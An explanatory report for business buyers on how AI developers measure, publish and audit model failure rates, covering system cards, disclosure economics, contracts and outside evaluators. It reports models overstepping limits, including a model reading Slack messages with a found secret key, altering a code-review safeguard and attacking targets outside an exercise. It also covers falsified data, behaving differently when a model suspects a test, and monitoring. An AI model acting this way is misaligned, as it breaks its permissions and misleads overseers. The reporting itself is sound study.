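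The insurer's records have two advantages over OpenAI's. They contain the insurer's own work, including the attachments that OpenAI left out, and they can include outcomes. For example, if an audit found that the old model approved a labour rate above the garage's contracted rate, the insurer can replay that invoice to see whether the new model catches the error. It could build a test from every past mistake it knows of. This wouldn't give a failure rate, for the same reason that OpenAI's difficult prompts don't, but it would show whether the new model repeats those mistakes.

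Grading the responses is the hardest part. With the imperfect reviewer from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 1% of good responses, the insurer would have to read about 600 false alarms to find 19 real cases of a fault as common as calculator hacking. The insurer could save effort where answers are easy to compare. For example, ordinary software can find repair estimates for which the old and new models calculate different totals, which means at least one model is wrong. The insurer would still miss faults that are visible only in the model's hidden reasoning.

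Tools also make testing harder. If the old model looked up a policy before answering, the insurer can give the new model the recorded result. But the new model may look up something else, and the insurer can't let it make real payments during a test.

OpenAI faced the same problem when it replayed coding tasks and had another language model simulate the tools' replies. At first, a model that compared real and simulated transcripts mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The insurer could likewise give its simulating model read-only access to its policy database, but it would have to build and test the system itself.

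The insurer should also replay some of its prompts with the old model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. If the replayed responses contain far more or far fewer faults than the recorded ones, something is wrong with the replay, and the figures for the new model are unreliable too.

Even an accurate replay covers only the insurer's past work. Staff may give a better model harder claims, and records from a year without a major storm include few of the claims that such a storm causes. The prompts may also favour the old model, because staff have learned to word them to avoid its mistakes. A replay also can't predict server faults that arise after release, like those that affected Claude in 2025.

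Finally, the developer can run its simulation before release and fix what it finds, but the insurer cannot start its replay until it has access to the new model. The insurer can partly make up for this by staying on the old version until the replay is complete, if the developer still offers that version.

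## What failure rates do developers publish?

A buyer with no past records to replay can still read what the developer has published. A system card may contain hundreds of percentages, but most are scores on tests the developer deliberately made difficult. A few are forecasts of how often the model will fail in ordinary use, and fewer still are rates the developer measured after release. These three kinds of figure can differ enormously for the same model and fault.

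### Two harassment figures for GPT-5.5

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a score of 0.822 for harassment on difficult prompts. The score is the share of responses that didn't break OpenAI's rules, so 17.8% did. OpenAI also estimates that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, or 56 per 100,000, would break the harassment policy. The failure rate on difficult prompts is about 320 times as high.

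The two figures are consistent because the difficult prompts come from cases that earlier models handled badly. GPT-5.4 scored 0.790 on the same test, so GPT-5.5 did slightly better. If the insurer used 17.8% as a forecast, it would expect 890 abusive responses a month instead of about three. The actual number may be far lower than three, because that estimate comes from consumer chat and few insurance claims invite harassment.

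OpenAI says the lower figure covers only the model's own behaviour, and that other safeguards should stop some bad responses from reaching users. It also warns that its method is experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

Difficult tests have errors of their own. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hateful content, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation.

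For a buyer, the estimate for ordinary traffic is still the more useful of the two. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *GPT-5.6* that it matters little if someone can trick a model into making hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice.

### The forecast for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. A reader who compared this with the 56 per 100,000 in the GPT-5.5 card would conclude that harassment had fallen by 85%.

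Most of the apparent improvement in harassment almost certainly comes from a change in OpenAI's method. The change was so large that OpenAI couldn't fairly compare GPT-5.5's real failure rates with the estimates in the earlier card. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it expected them to produce about the same amount of disallowed content on average. Only two categories changed significantly: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

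Even the two significant changes are uncertain. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't adjust for testing many categories. If it tested ten categories and nothing had really changed, it would still expect about one significant result by chance.

The card includes a useful check on the method. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic, as it had done with GPT-5.4, and the typical error was a factor of 1.2. Most of the larger errors were in rare categories, where chance has more effect. So the simulation reproduces ChatGPT fairly well, but OpenAI didn't verify a forecast for a new model. It promised to prioritize verifying forecasts in future cards.

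### Serious misbehaviour in coding work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates how often a model that can run commands or change files will do something harmful. The estimate comes from 54,218 simulated coding tasks taken from OpenAI staff's past work. OpenAI gave the same tasks to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and an automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
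|---|---|---|
| Tasks rated 3 or higher | 73 | 34 |
| Rate per 100,000 tasks | 135 | 63 |
| Tasks rated 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

A rating of 3 means that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that prevented staff from releasing unreviewed code.

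The difference between the models is too large to be due to chance, but Astra's rate is less certain because it is based on only 34 cases. Its 95% range is roughly 43 to 88 per 100,000, before allowing for any mistakes by the monitor. OpenAI's public summary of the card says only "roughly half as many flags", without the counts readers would need to calculate a rate.

Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning mentioned this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol, but this doesn't exclude cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

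OpenAI later ran a similar comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model. It found 83 serious cases per 100,000 tasks for GPT-6 Sol and 131 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly the same in both comparisons, which suggests that the method gives consistent results when OpenAI doesn't change it.

These rates are much harder to compare with older ones. In April, OpenAI put the rate of serious misbehaviour at 0.01%, or 10 per 100,000, for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 13 times as high. Some of the rise may be real, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted. But OpenAI had also gone from tracking 6 kinds of misbehaviour to tracking 11.

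### Rates measured after release

The 20 rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 are still the clearest example of figures from real use. They appeared in a research paper three months after the model's release, so a buyer who read only the system cards could easily have missed them.

OpenAI's cards sometimes mention results from real use without giving a rate. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the August updates to ChatGPT, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of safe responses fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so unsafe responses tripled. Yet when OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) makes a similar statement about an earlier model.

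This is reassuring only if the trial was large enough. Suppose the old model gave unsafe help with self-harm 3.7 times in 100,000 responses, as GPT-5.4 did. By the formula for comparing two versions, OpenAI would need about 210,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate. OpenAI has plenty of traffic for that, but the card doesn't give the trial's size, so a buyer can't tell whether it was large enough.

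### Figures about users

Some published percentages describe a model's users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

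OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages involve suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% involve psychosis or mania. These figures show how often ChatGPT faces a difficult situation, but not how often it handles one badly, since a person may write about suicide and receive an excellent response.

At the same time, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80% after an update on which it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. An 80% reduction could mean a fall from 100 to 20 per 100,000 or from 10 to 2, and a buyer would need the starting rate to know which.

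Anthropic's study of disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?*, is harder to classify because it rates what the user and Claude do together. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user in three ways:

- Claude could distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. This potential was severe in about one in 1,300 conversations.
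- Claude could replace the user's values with its own, for example by declaring who is in the wrong in a relationship. This was severe in about one in 2,100.
- Claude could lead the user to act against their own values, for example by writing a personal message that they send unchanged and later regret. This was severe in about one in 6,000.

These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers usually couldn't see whether a user acted on what Claude wrote. Users often asked Claude to make decisions for them, and they tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others. As with the GPT-4o update, a count of complaints would therefore miss much of the problem.

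The study found that such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't establish why. Claude may have changed, or people may have begun to trust it with more personal questions, so a buyer can't treat the increase as evidence that newer versions of Claude are worse.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports safety results as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the underlying failure rates. Readers can see which model did better on a test, but not how often either one fails.

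In the same month, xAI published a figure closer to a failure rate for ordinary use. It tested Grok 4.1 on real questions from users seeking information and reported a hallucination rate of 4.22%, down from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast. Since xAI chose questions that called for facts, the rate across all of Grok's traffic could be much lower.

Meta publishes prevalence figures for its social networks. In early 2025, it estimated that posts with bullying or harassment accounted for 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook. Meta was counting views of posts that people had written, not responses from its AI models, so its estimate isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.056% for GPT-5.5.

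For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader comparison, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. The 2025 edition gave Anthropic 46 points, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company that sells mainly to businesses can score high.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. This may be partly because the researchers added harder criteria on usage data and monitoring, and scored some companies for the first time. They found that companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models are used and what effects they have after release. A buyer would look for failure rates in that last category.

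A company with a high total score doesn't necessarily publish failure rates. OpenAI scored below both Anthropic and Google, but its 2026 system cards contain detailed forecasts of how often its models will fail.

### Comparing the figures

Developers don't all count the same things, as these examples show.

| Published figure | Per 100,000 | Counted out of | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.5, difficult test | 17,800 | Test responses | The model |
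| Harassment, GPT-5.5, forecast | 56 | ChatGPT responses | The model |
| Serious misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra, forecast | 63 | OpenAI's coding tasks | The model |
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.4, measured | 35.2 | ChatGPT responses | The model |
| Signs of suicidal planning | 150 | Weekly ChatGPT users | Users |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 77 | Claude conversations | Users and the model |

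A buyer can sometimes convert a failure rate from one unit to another. If a fault occurs in 8.6 of every 100,000 responses and a conversation has ten responses, up to 86 in 100,000 conversations will contain the fault. It is harder for the buyer to correct for differences in what each developer counts as a fault, how strict its grader is, or what its users ask for. A developer with stricter rules could report a higher failure rate for a model that behaves better.

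Even scores from the same developer can change for reasons unrelated to the model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model for everyday chat, on difficult prompts in May 2026 and listed it again in the August card.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant's score in May | Its score in August |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.878 | 0.844 |
| Gore | 0.703 | 0.604 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.836 |

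The differences don't come from later updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, which the August card lists separately. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test data change over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards. A buyer can compare models within one table but can't track a model's progress across successive cards.

A model's name isn't always enough to identify it. In August, ChatGPT switched to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Codex and ChatGPT Work, which is ChatGPT for longer tasks, kept the July version. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting because most ChatGPT users get quick answers. A business that uses a higher setting could see different results.

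### Updates and outside checks

OpenAI revised the Astra card three times in the month after its release. It clarified its alignment results, corrected a set of health scores and added results for other products. It also ran slightly updated versions of some tests. On one, which measures how often a model tries to get around a blocked command, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. None of these revisions added failure rates from customers' use of Astra. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further additions from October, including updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

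The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the outside organisations that have checked some of Astra's behaviour, gave it difficult cybersecurity exercises with simulated internet access. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute couldn't tell how Astra would behave in a real one. The result still suggests that a buyer may be able to prevent some failures by stating limits clearly.

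Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts at one task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days with Astra, which often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rate substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Both organisations ran their own tests, so they didn't verify the rates that OpenAI calculates from its users' conversations. An outside auditor could verify those rates by independently grading a sample of the same conversations.

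*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* uses the published figures to argue that Astra improved most in tests resembling a recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that it was only two or three times better than GPT-5.6 Sol in more realistic work. Astra's card supports the second claim when the models have their default instructions on when to ask for permission, but Astra's lead is larger without those instructions.

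### What a business can take from them

OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary traffic come from consumer ChatGPT and from its own staff's coding work, so none of them covers ordinary business use. OpenAI cautions that the coding forecasts are a better guide to risks inside the company than to safety elsewhere.

The closest match to the insurer's work is a test in which OpenAI had models use email, sales and project-management software. With the default instructions on permission, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.0%. For unauthorised transactions, the figures were 4.3% and 7.4%. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, so the insurer shouldn't expect 4.3% of its payments to go wrong. But the results are reasonable evidence that Astra is the safer of the two for such work.

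The way a business uses a model can also change how often the model fails. OpenAI tested Astra in dots, which are agents that keep working for a user over time, by giving them a series of related tasks with changing limits. A monitor flagged moderate breaches of those limits in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. An insurer that gives an agent one claim at a time may therefore have fewer problems than an insurer that leaves the agent running all day, even if both use the same model.

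OpenAI now lets enterprise customers receive automatic alerts when its monitor detects possible misalignment in their use of Codex, ChatGPT or the API. A customer that recorded these alerts and the number of tasks monitored could estimate the failure rate in its own work, though false alarms and missed failures would distort the estimate.

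## Why would a developer reveal failures that only it can see?

OpenAI published how often GPT-5.4 fails in consumer ChatGPT, including some rates that had risen sharply. It could have kept the rates private, since ordinary buyers had no way to work them out. A well-known argument in economics predicts that sellers in this position will disclose even bad news, because buyers will assume the worst about a seller that stays silent. The market for AI models only partly meets the argument's conditions.

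### How silence unravels

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose five developers sell models that differ only in how often they show one costly fault. The failure rates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per 100,000 responses. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it for free. Buyers know the five rates but not which developer has which.

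The insurer with 5,000 interactions a month loses $200 on each failure, so every 10 failures per 100,000 interactions cost it $100 a month. If no developer discloses its rate, the insurer assumes the average of 30 and pays each one $300 a month less than it would pay for a model that never failed. Developer A can reduce this discount to $100 by proving that its rate is 10. The other four then have an average rate of 35, so the insurer demands a $350 discount from each of them, and developer B has a reason to disclose too.

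| Still silent | Rate the insurer assumes, per 100,000 | Next to disclose | Monthly gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 30 | A (10) | $200 |
| B, C, D, E | 35 | B (20) | $150 |
| C, D, E | 40 | C (30) | $100 |
| D, E | 45 | D (40) | $50 |
| E | 50 | Nobody | $0 |

Developer E gains nothing by staying silent, because the insurer can now deduce its rate. Economists call this process unravelling. It works without laws or goodwill, but only if developers know their rates, can prove them cheaply and define the fault in the same way, and buyers are suspicious of silence.

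### Where the argument breaks down

If disclosure costs a developer $75 a month per customer, D will not disclose to gain $50. D and E both stay silent, and the insurer can't tell them apart. A developer with 10,000 such customers would have to spend $750,000 a month on measurement to reach $75 each, so measuring is probably not the main obstacle. The larger cost may come from what other people do with the figure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing for developers, warns that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A published failure rate could also become evidence.

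A developer may also be silent because it has never measured the rate. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility gives companies with bad news somewhere to hide. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, build it into a model of companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If q is the probability that a silent company hasn't measured its risk, buyers should assume:

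assumed rate = q × (average rate of all companies) + (1 − q) × (average rate of companies hiding a result)

Suppose each developer in the example has a 50% chance of having measured its rate. Out of 100 such developers, 50 are silent because they don't know their rates, which average 30. Another 20 are silent because they know their rates are 40 or 50. So q is 50/70, or about 71%, and the insurer should assume that a silent developer has a rate of 34.3. A developer that knows its rate is 30 still gains by disclosing it, but those at 40 and 50 stay silent because the insurer then assumes a rate lower than their true one.

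The insurer treats developers that haven't measured as slightly worse than average, which puts them at a disadvantage. They would like to prove their ignorance, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a company doesn't know something.

OpenAI couldn't credibly claim it had never measured calculator hacking in ChatGPT. A developer could more easily claim not to know how often its model fails in business traffic it doesn't keep, or how common a fault is if nobody outside the company has named it.

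Disclosure is less informative when developers define failures differently. Suppose developer C, with a true rate of 30, uses a strict definition that leaves out half the cases. It can truthfully publish a rate of 15 and appear safer than B, which counts every case and publishes 20. If buyers suspect this, they will trust B's figure less as well, and B will gain less from publishing it. Developers can also choose which faults to report. In principle, buyers should be suspicious of each fault a developer leaves out, but they can only notice the absence of faults they have heard of.

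### Buyers who trust silence too much

Unravelling also fails if buyers don't draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a game in which senders could share or withhold private information and receivers had to act on whatever they learned. Senders shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

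A corporate purchasing department may be more suspicious than people playing a game. But it still needs feedback, and getting enough is a serious problem when failures are rare. If the insurer assumes that a silent developer has a rate of 30 per 100,000 and the true rate is 50, it will see an average of 2.5 failures a month instead of the 1.5 it expects. It could easily go a year without realising its assumption was wrong.

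A modest number of trusting buyers can keep a developer quiet. Suppose half the buyers assume that a silent developer is average and demand a $300 discount, while the other half work out that only D and E are silent and demand $450. The average discount for a silent developer is then $375. D would have to give a $400 discount if it disclosed its failures, so it stays silent. A trusting insurer that buys from E expects failures to cost it $300 a month, but they cost it $500.

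Safer companies may have little reason to warn buyers who always assume a product is safe. In a theoretical model of product safety, *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that a small fraction of such buyers raises profits for both safer and less safe products, and weakens the incentive to disclose. An article on VoxEU, a website for economic research, suggests that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence" when companies don't disclose.

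### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage measurement

A law could require developers to publish every failure rate they calculate. This would help buyers if developers kept calculating the same rates, but they might calculate fewer. As Polinsky and Shavell explain, a company that can hide bad results has more to gain from testing its product than one that must publish whatever it finds.

The five-developer example illustrates the effect. Suppose a developer's rate is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, and the developer doesn't yet know which. It is deciding whether to analyse its logs, and half of the other developers have already analysed theirs.

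| | Disclosure is voluntary | Disclosure is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly discount if it analyses its logs | $257 | $300 |
| Monthly discount if it doesn't | $343 | $300 |
| Gain from analysing them | $86 | $0 |

When disclosure is voluntary, the developer publishes a good result and hides a bad one, so measuring failures can only help it. If it doesn't measure them, the insurer charges it more on the suspicion that it is hiding something. When disclosure is compulsory, the gains from good results and the losses from bad ones cancel out on average, and the insurer doesn't penalize a developer for honestly saying it doesn't know, so the developer has no commercial reason to measure.

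The example exaggerates by assuming that the insurer always buys and only the price changes. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, measuring still has some value under compulsory disclosure, because a company that knows its product's risk can set a more profitable price, but the incentive to measure is always weaker than under voluntary disclosure. They find that society could be better off under either rule. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that companies would otherwise hide, but companies measure more when disclosure is voluntary, so they have more good news to share.

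A developer has several ways to avoid learning its failure rates. It could delete its logs sooner or run fewer graders. It could also read flagged conversations without counting the rest, which would give it examples but no way to calculate a rate. A regulator would find it hard to prove that the developer knew a rate it had never calculated.

Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could also dictate how much companies measure, but regulators rarely know enough to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider who weighs 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier. A law could require developers to grade 500,000 business responses a month for 20 named faults. Developers would then have to look for those faults, but the law wouldn't give them any reason to look for others.

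The model also leaves out the most obvious reason to measure a fault, which is to fix it, because it assumes that a company can discover a product's risk but not change it. A developer that finds a failure rate of 50 can retrain its AI system and publish a lower rate later, so it would have some reason to analyse its logs even if it had to publish everything.

### Reasons to disclose anyway

Finding a fault early can save a developer a great deal of trouble. A fault with a rate of 50 per 100,000 would cost 10,000 customers like the insurer a combined $5 million a month. The developer doesn't pay this directly, but it may face complaints, lose business or have to withdraw the model. This is a strong reason to measure failures privately, but not to publish the results.

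Developers have more reason to publish failures when buyers can use the information to protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a drug that causes fewer side effects when people take it with meals. Similarly, an insurer that knows a model sometimes misuses its browser to do sums can use ordinary software for them instead, which makes the model more useful to the insurer and so worth more. Clear limits made a large difference in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises with Astra, so warnings of this kind could be very valuable. Still, Polinsky and Shavell find that companies would withhold sufficiently bad news.

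A developer that wants repeat business also has a reason to be honest, because most buyers can leave if they feel misled. But the insurer can't punish a developer for hiding a failure rate unless it finds out. A customer with millions of graded interactions could find out, so a developer that hides a high failure rate risks losing its most valuable customers. It could reduce that risk by privately telling only those customers.

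Competition to sell to banks, insurers and hospitals could start the unravelling. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to large companies using AI. If one developer won a group of banks as customers by showing them failure rates for their kind of work, its rivals would have to explain why they couldn't do the same. Here too, the developer might share the figures only under a confidentiality agreement, which would leave smaller buyers no better informed.

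Legal liability can make disclosure less important. Under strict liability, a developer must compensate buyers for every failure, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that buyers then don't need to know the failure rate, because the developer builds the expected cost of compensation into its price, and a model that fails more often costs more. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. Companies therefore take enough care to avoid paying, buyers bear the remaining losses, and developers again have an incentive to hide bad news.

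### Contract terms

Developers' standard terms have tended to leave buyers with the losses from failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five sold their services "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy. They generally limited their liability to $200 or less, or to what the buyer had paid. The institute argued that small businesses would lack the bargaining power to change these terms.

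That survey dates from October 2023, so it is weak evidence about the terms on offer now. Large customers can also negotiate their own terms. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) to keep up their sales. But an indemnity that covers only copyright claims, for instance, wouldn't help an insurer that overpaid a garage.

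A developer could, for example, sign a contract promising to pay the insurer $200 for each proven failure. A developer with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would expect to pay $100 a month, and one with a rate of 50 would expect to pay $500, so the promise would cost the safer developer less. Grossman's 1981 paper was partly about warranties, from which buyers can learn about quality in this way even if nobody publishes a figure.

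Alternatively, the developer could guarantee a maximum rate. Suppose it promises no more than 20 failures per 100,000 interactions and pays compensation if the insurer finds more than 18 in a year's 60,000 interactions. If the true rate is 20, the insurer would find 12 failures on average, and the developer has about a 4% chance of having to pay. If the true rate is 50, the insurer would find 30 on average, and the developer will almost certainly pay. This works only if the insurer recognises every failure and the developer doesn't change the model during the year in a way that alters the rate.

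Neither clause requires access to the developer's usage data, because the insurer counts failures in its own work. Only the two parties see the result, unless they agree to publish it.

A notification clause could draw on the developer's wider experience by obliging it to tell the insurer within 30 days of finding a fault above a certain rate in any customer's traffic. But a developer that didn't look for faults would have nothing to report, which is also a problem with compulsory disclosure. So the contract would also have to commit the developer to grading a minimum number of responses each month, and the insurer would need some way to check that it had.

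### Outside auditors

An auditor could confirm a failure rate without making customers' conversations public. Tomei and colleagues see audits as a compromise between secrecy, which prevents outside scrutiny, and full disclosure, which could expose a company's technology.

Suppose a developer reports 246 cases of calculator hacking in 700,000 conversations. An auditor could read all 246 to remove false alarms, then read a random sample of the other conversations to look for missed cases. If the developer's grader had missed as many cases as it caught, a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain 3.5 missed cases on average, and the auditor would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one. This is a manageable amount of reading, but the auditor would need access to the conversations and the ability to recognise the fault.

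The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't clearly provide for this. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The promises are voluntary, and a company could plausibly keep them without letting the auditor grade any customer conversations.

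Evaluators more often run their own tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that such results are hard to apply outside the specific settings tested. An auditor who checked responses from real use would avoid much of this difficulty, at least for the customers whose responses were in the sample.

### Evaluators inside the companies

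In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match this. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the bank examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

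Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. They can inspect how Anthropic assesses risk, but they can't regrade customers' conversations to check a failure rate.

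Summaries like those METR received in Anthropic's spring pilot could help an evaluator judge whether a reported failure rate was plausible, but not whether a particular response was wrong.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Requires Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
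| Third, which includes METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic can redact only narrow kinds of information that it defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted contents. A buyer will therefore be able to read METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices, even when they are unfavourable. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

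Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture raises more doubts about independence. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

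OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators can use some of the resources OpenAI's researchers have, including training data, source code and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

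Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether difficult tests can provoke this behaviour, whether models have attempted it during OpenAI's internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI is giving them access to behaviour that its monitors have flagged. These first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they are unlikely to produce a failure rate for customers' work.

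Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so buyers would at least know where the evidence was incomplete.

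Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive company information.

### The Illinois audit law

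Illinois has gone further than these voluntary arrangements by requiring independent audits. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, and the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Similar laws in California and New York don't require audits.

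Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require it to read documents on site without taking copies.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, most of which concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escapes control. An auditor might need some usage data to check how a developer monitors these dangers, but has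 no duty to measure how often a model misstates a tool result or approves the wrong labour rate.

Buyers will see part of the audit report, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer can remove trade secrets and information that could threaten security, but must generally describe what it has removed and why. The law firm Akerman calls the law's approach "buyer beware" because the law leaves the public to judge the safety plans that developers publish.

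The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this wouldn't cover an ordinary failure rate in a sales presentation. Developers can have the same auditor check those rates too. The law encourages them to disclose more about their models than it requires.

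## Do incident reports reach the buyers who need them?

Buyers could also learn about rare faults from one another, without waiting for a developer to publish its failure rates. Suppose an employee at the insurer notices a case of calculator hacking. Another insurer that uses the same model for the same work would want to know about this. For an incident report to reach it, several things have to happen:

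1. The employee recognises that the model is at fault.
2. The employee tells whoever manages the software.
3. The insurer reports the fault to the developer, a regulator or a public database.
4. The recipient confirms the fault.
5. The recipient publishes the report or passes it on.
6. Someone at the second insurer reads it and sees that it applies to their own work.

A report can stop at any of these points. If it had a 50% chance of getting past each one, only one case in 64 would reach the second insurer. With 44 independent cases, there would be an even chance that at least one got through. But reports of the same fault tend to stop for the same reason. If employees can't tell that the model never ran a search, none of them will report it, however many cases there are.

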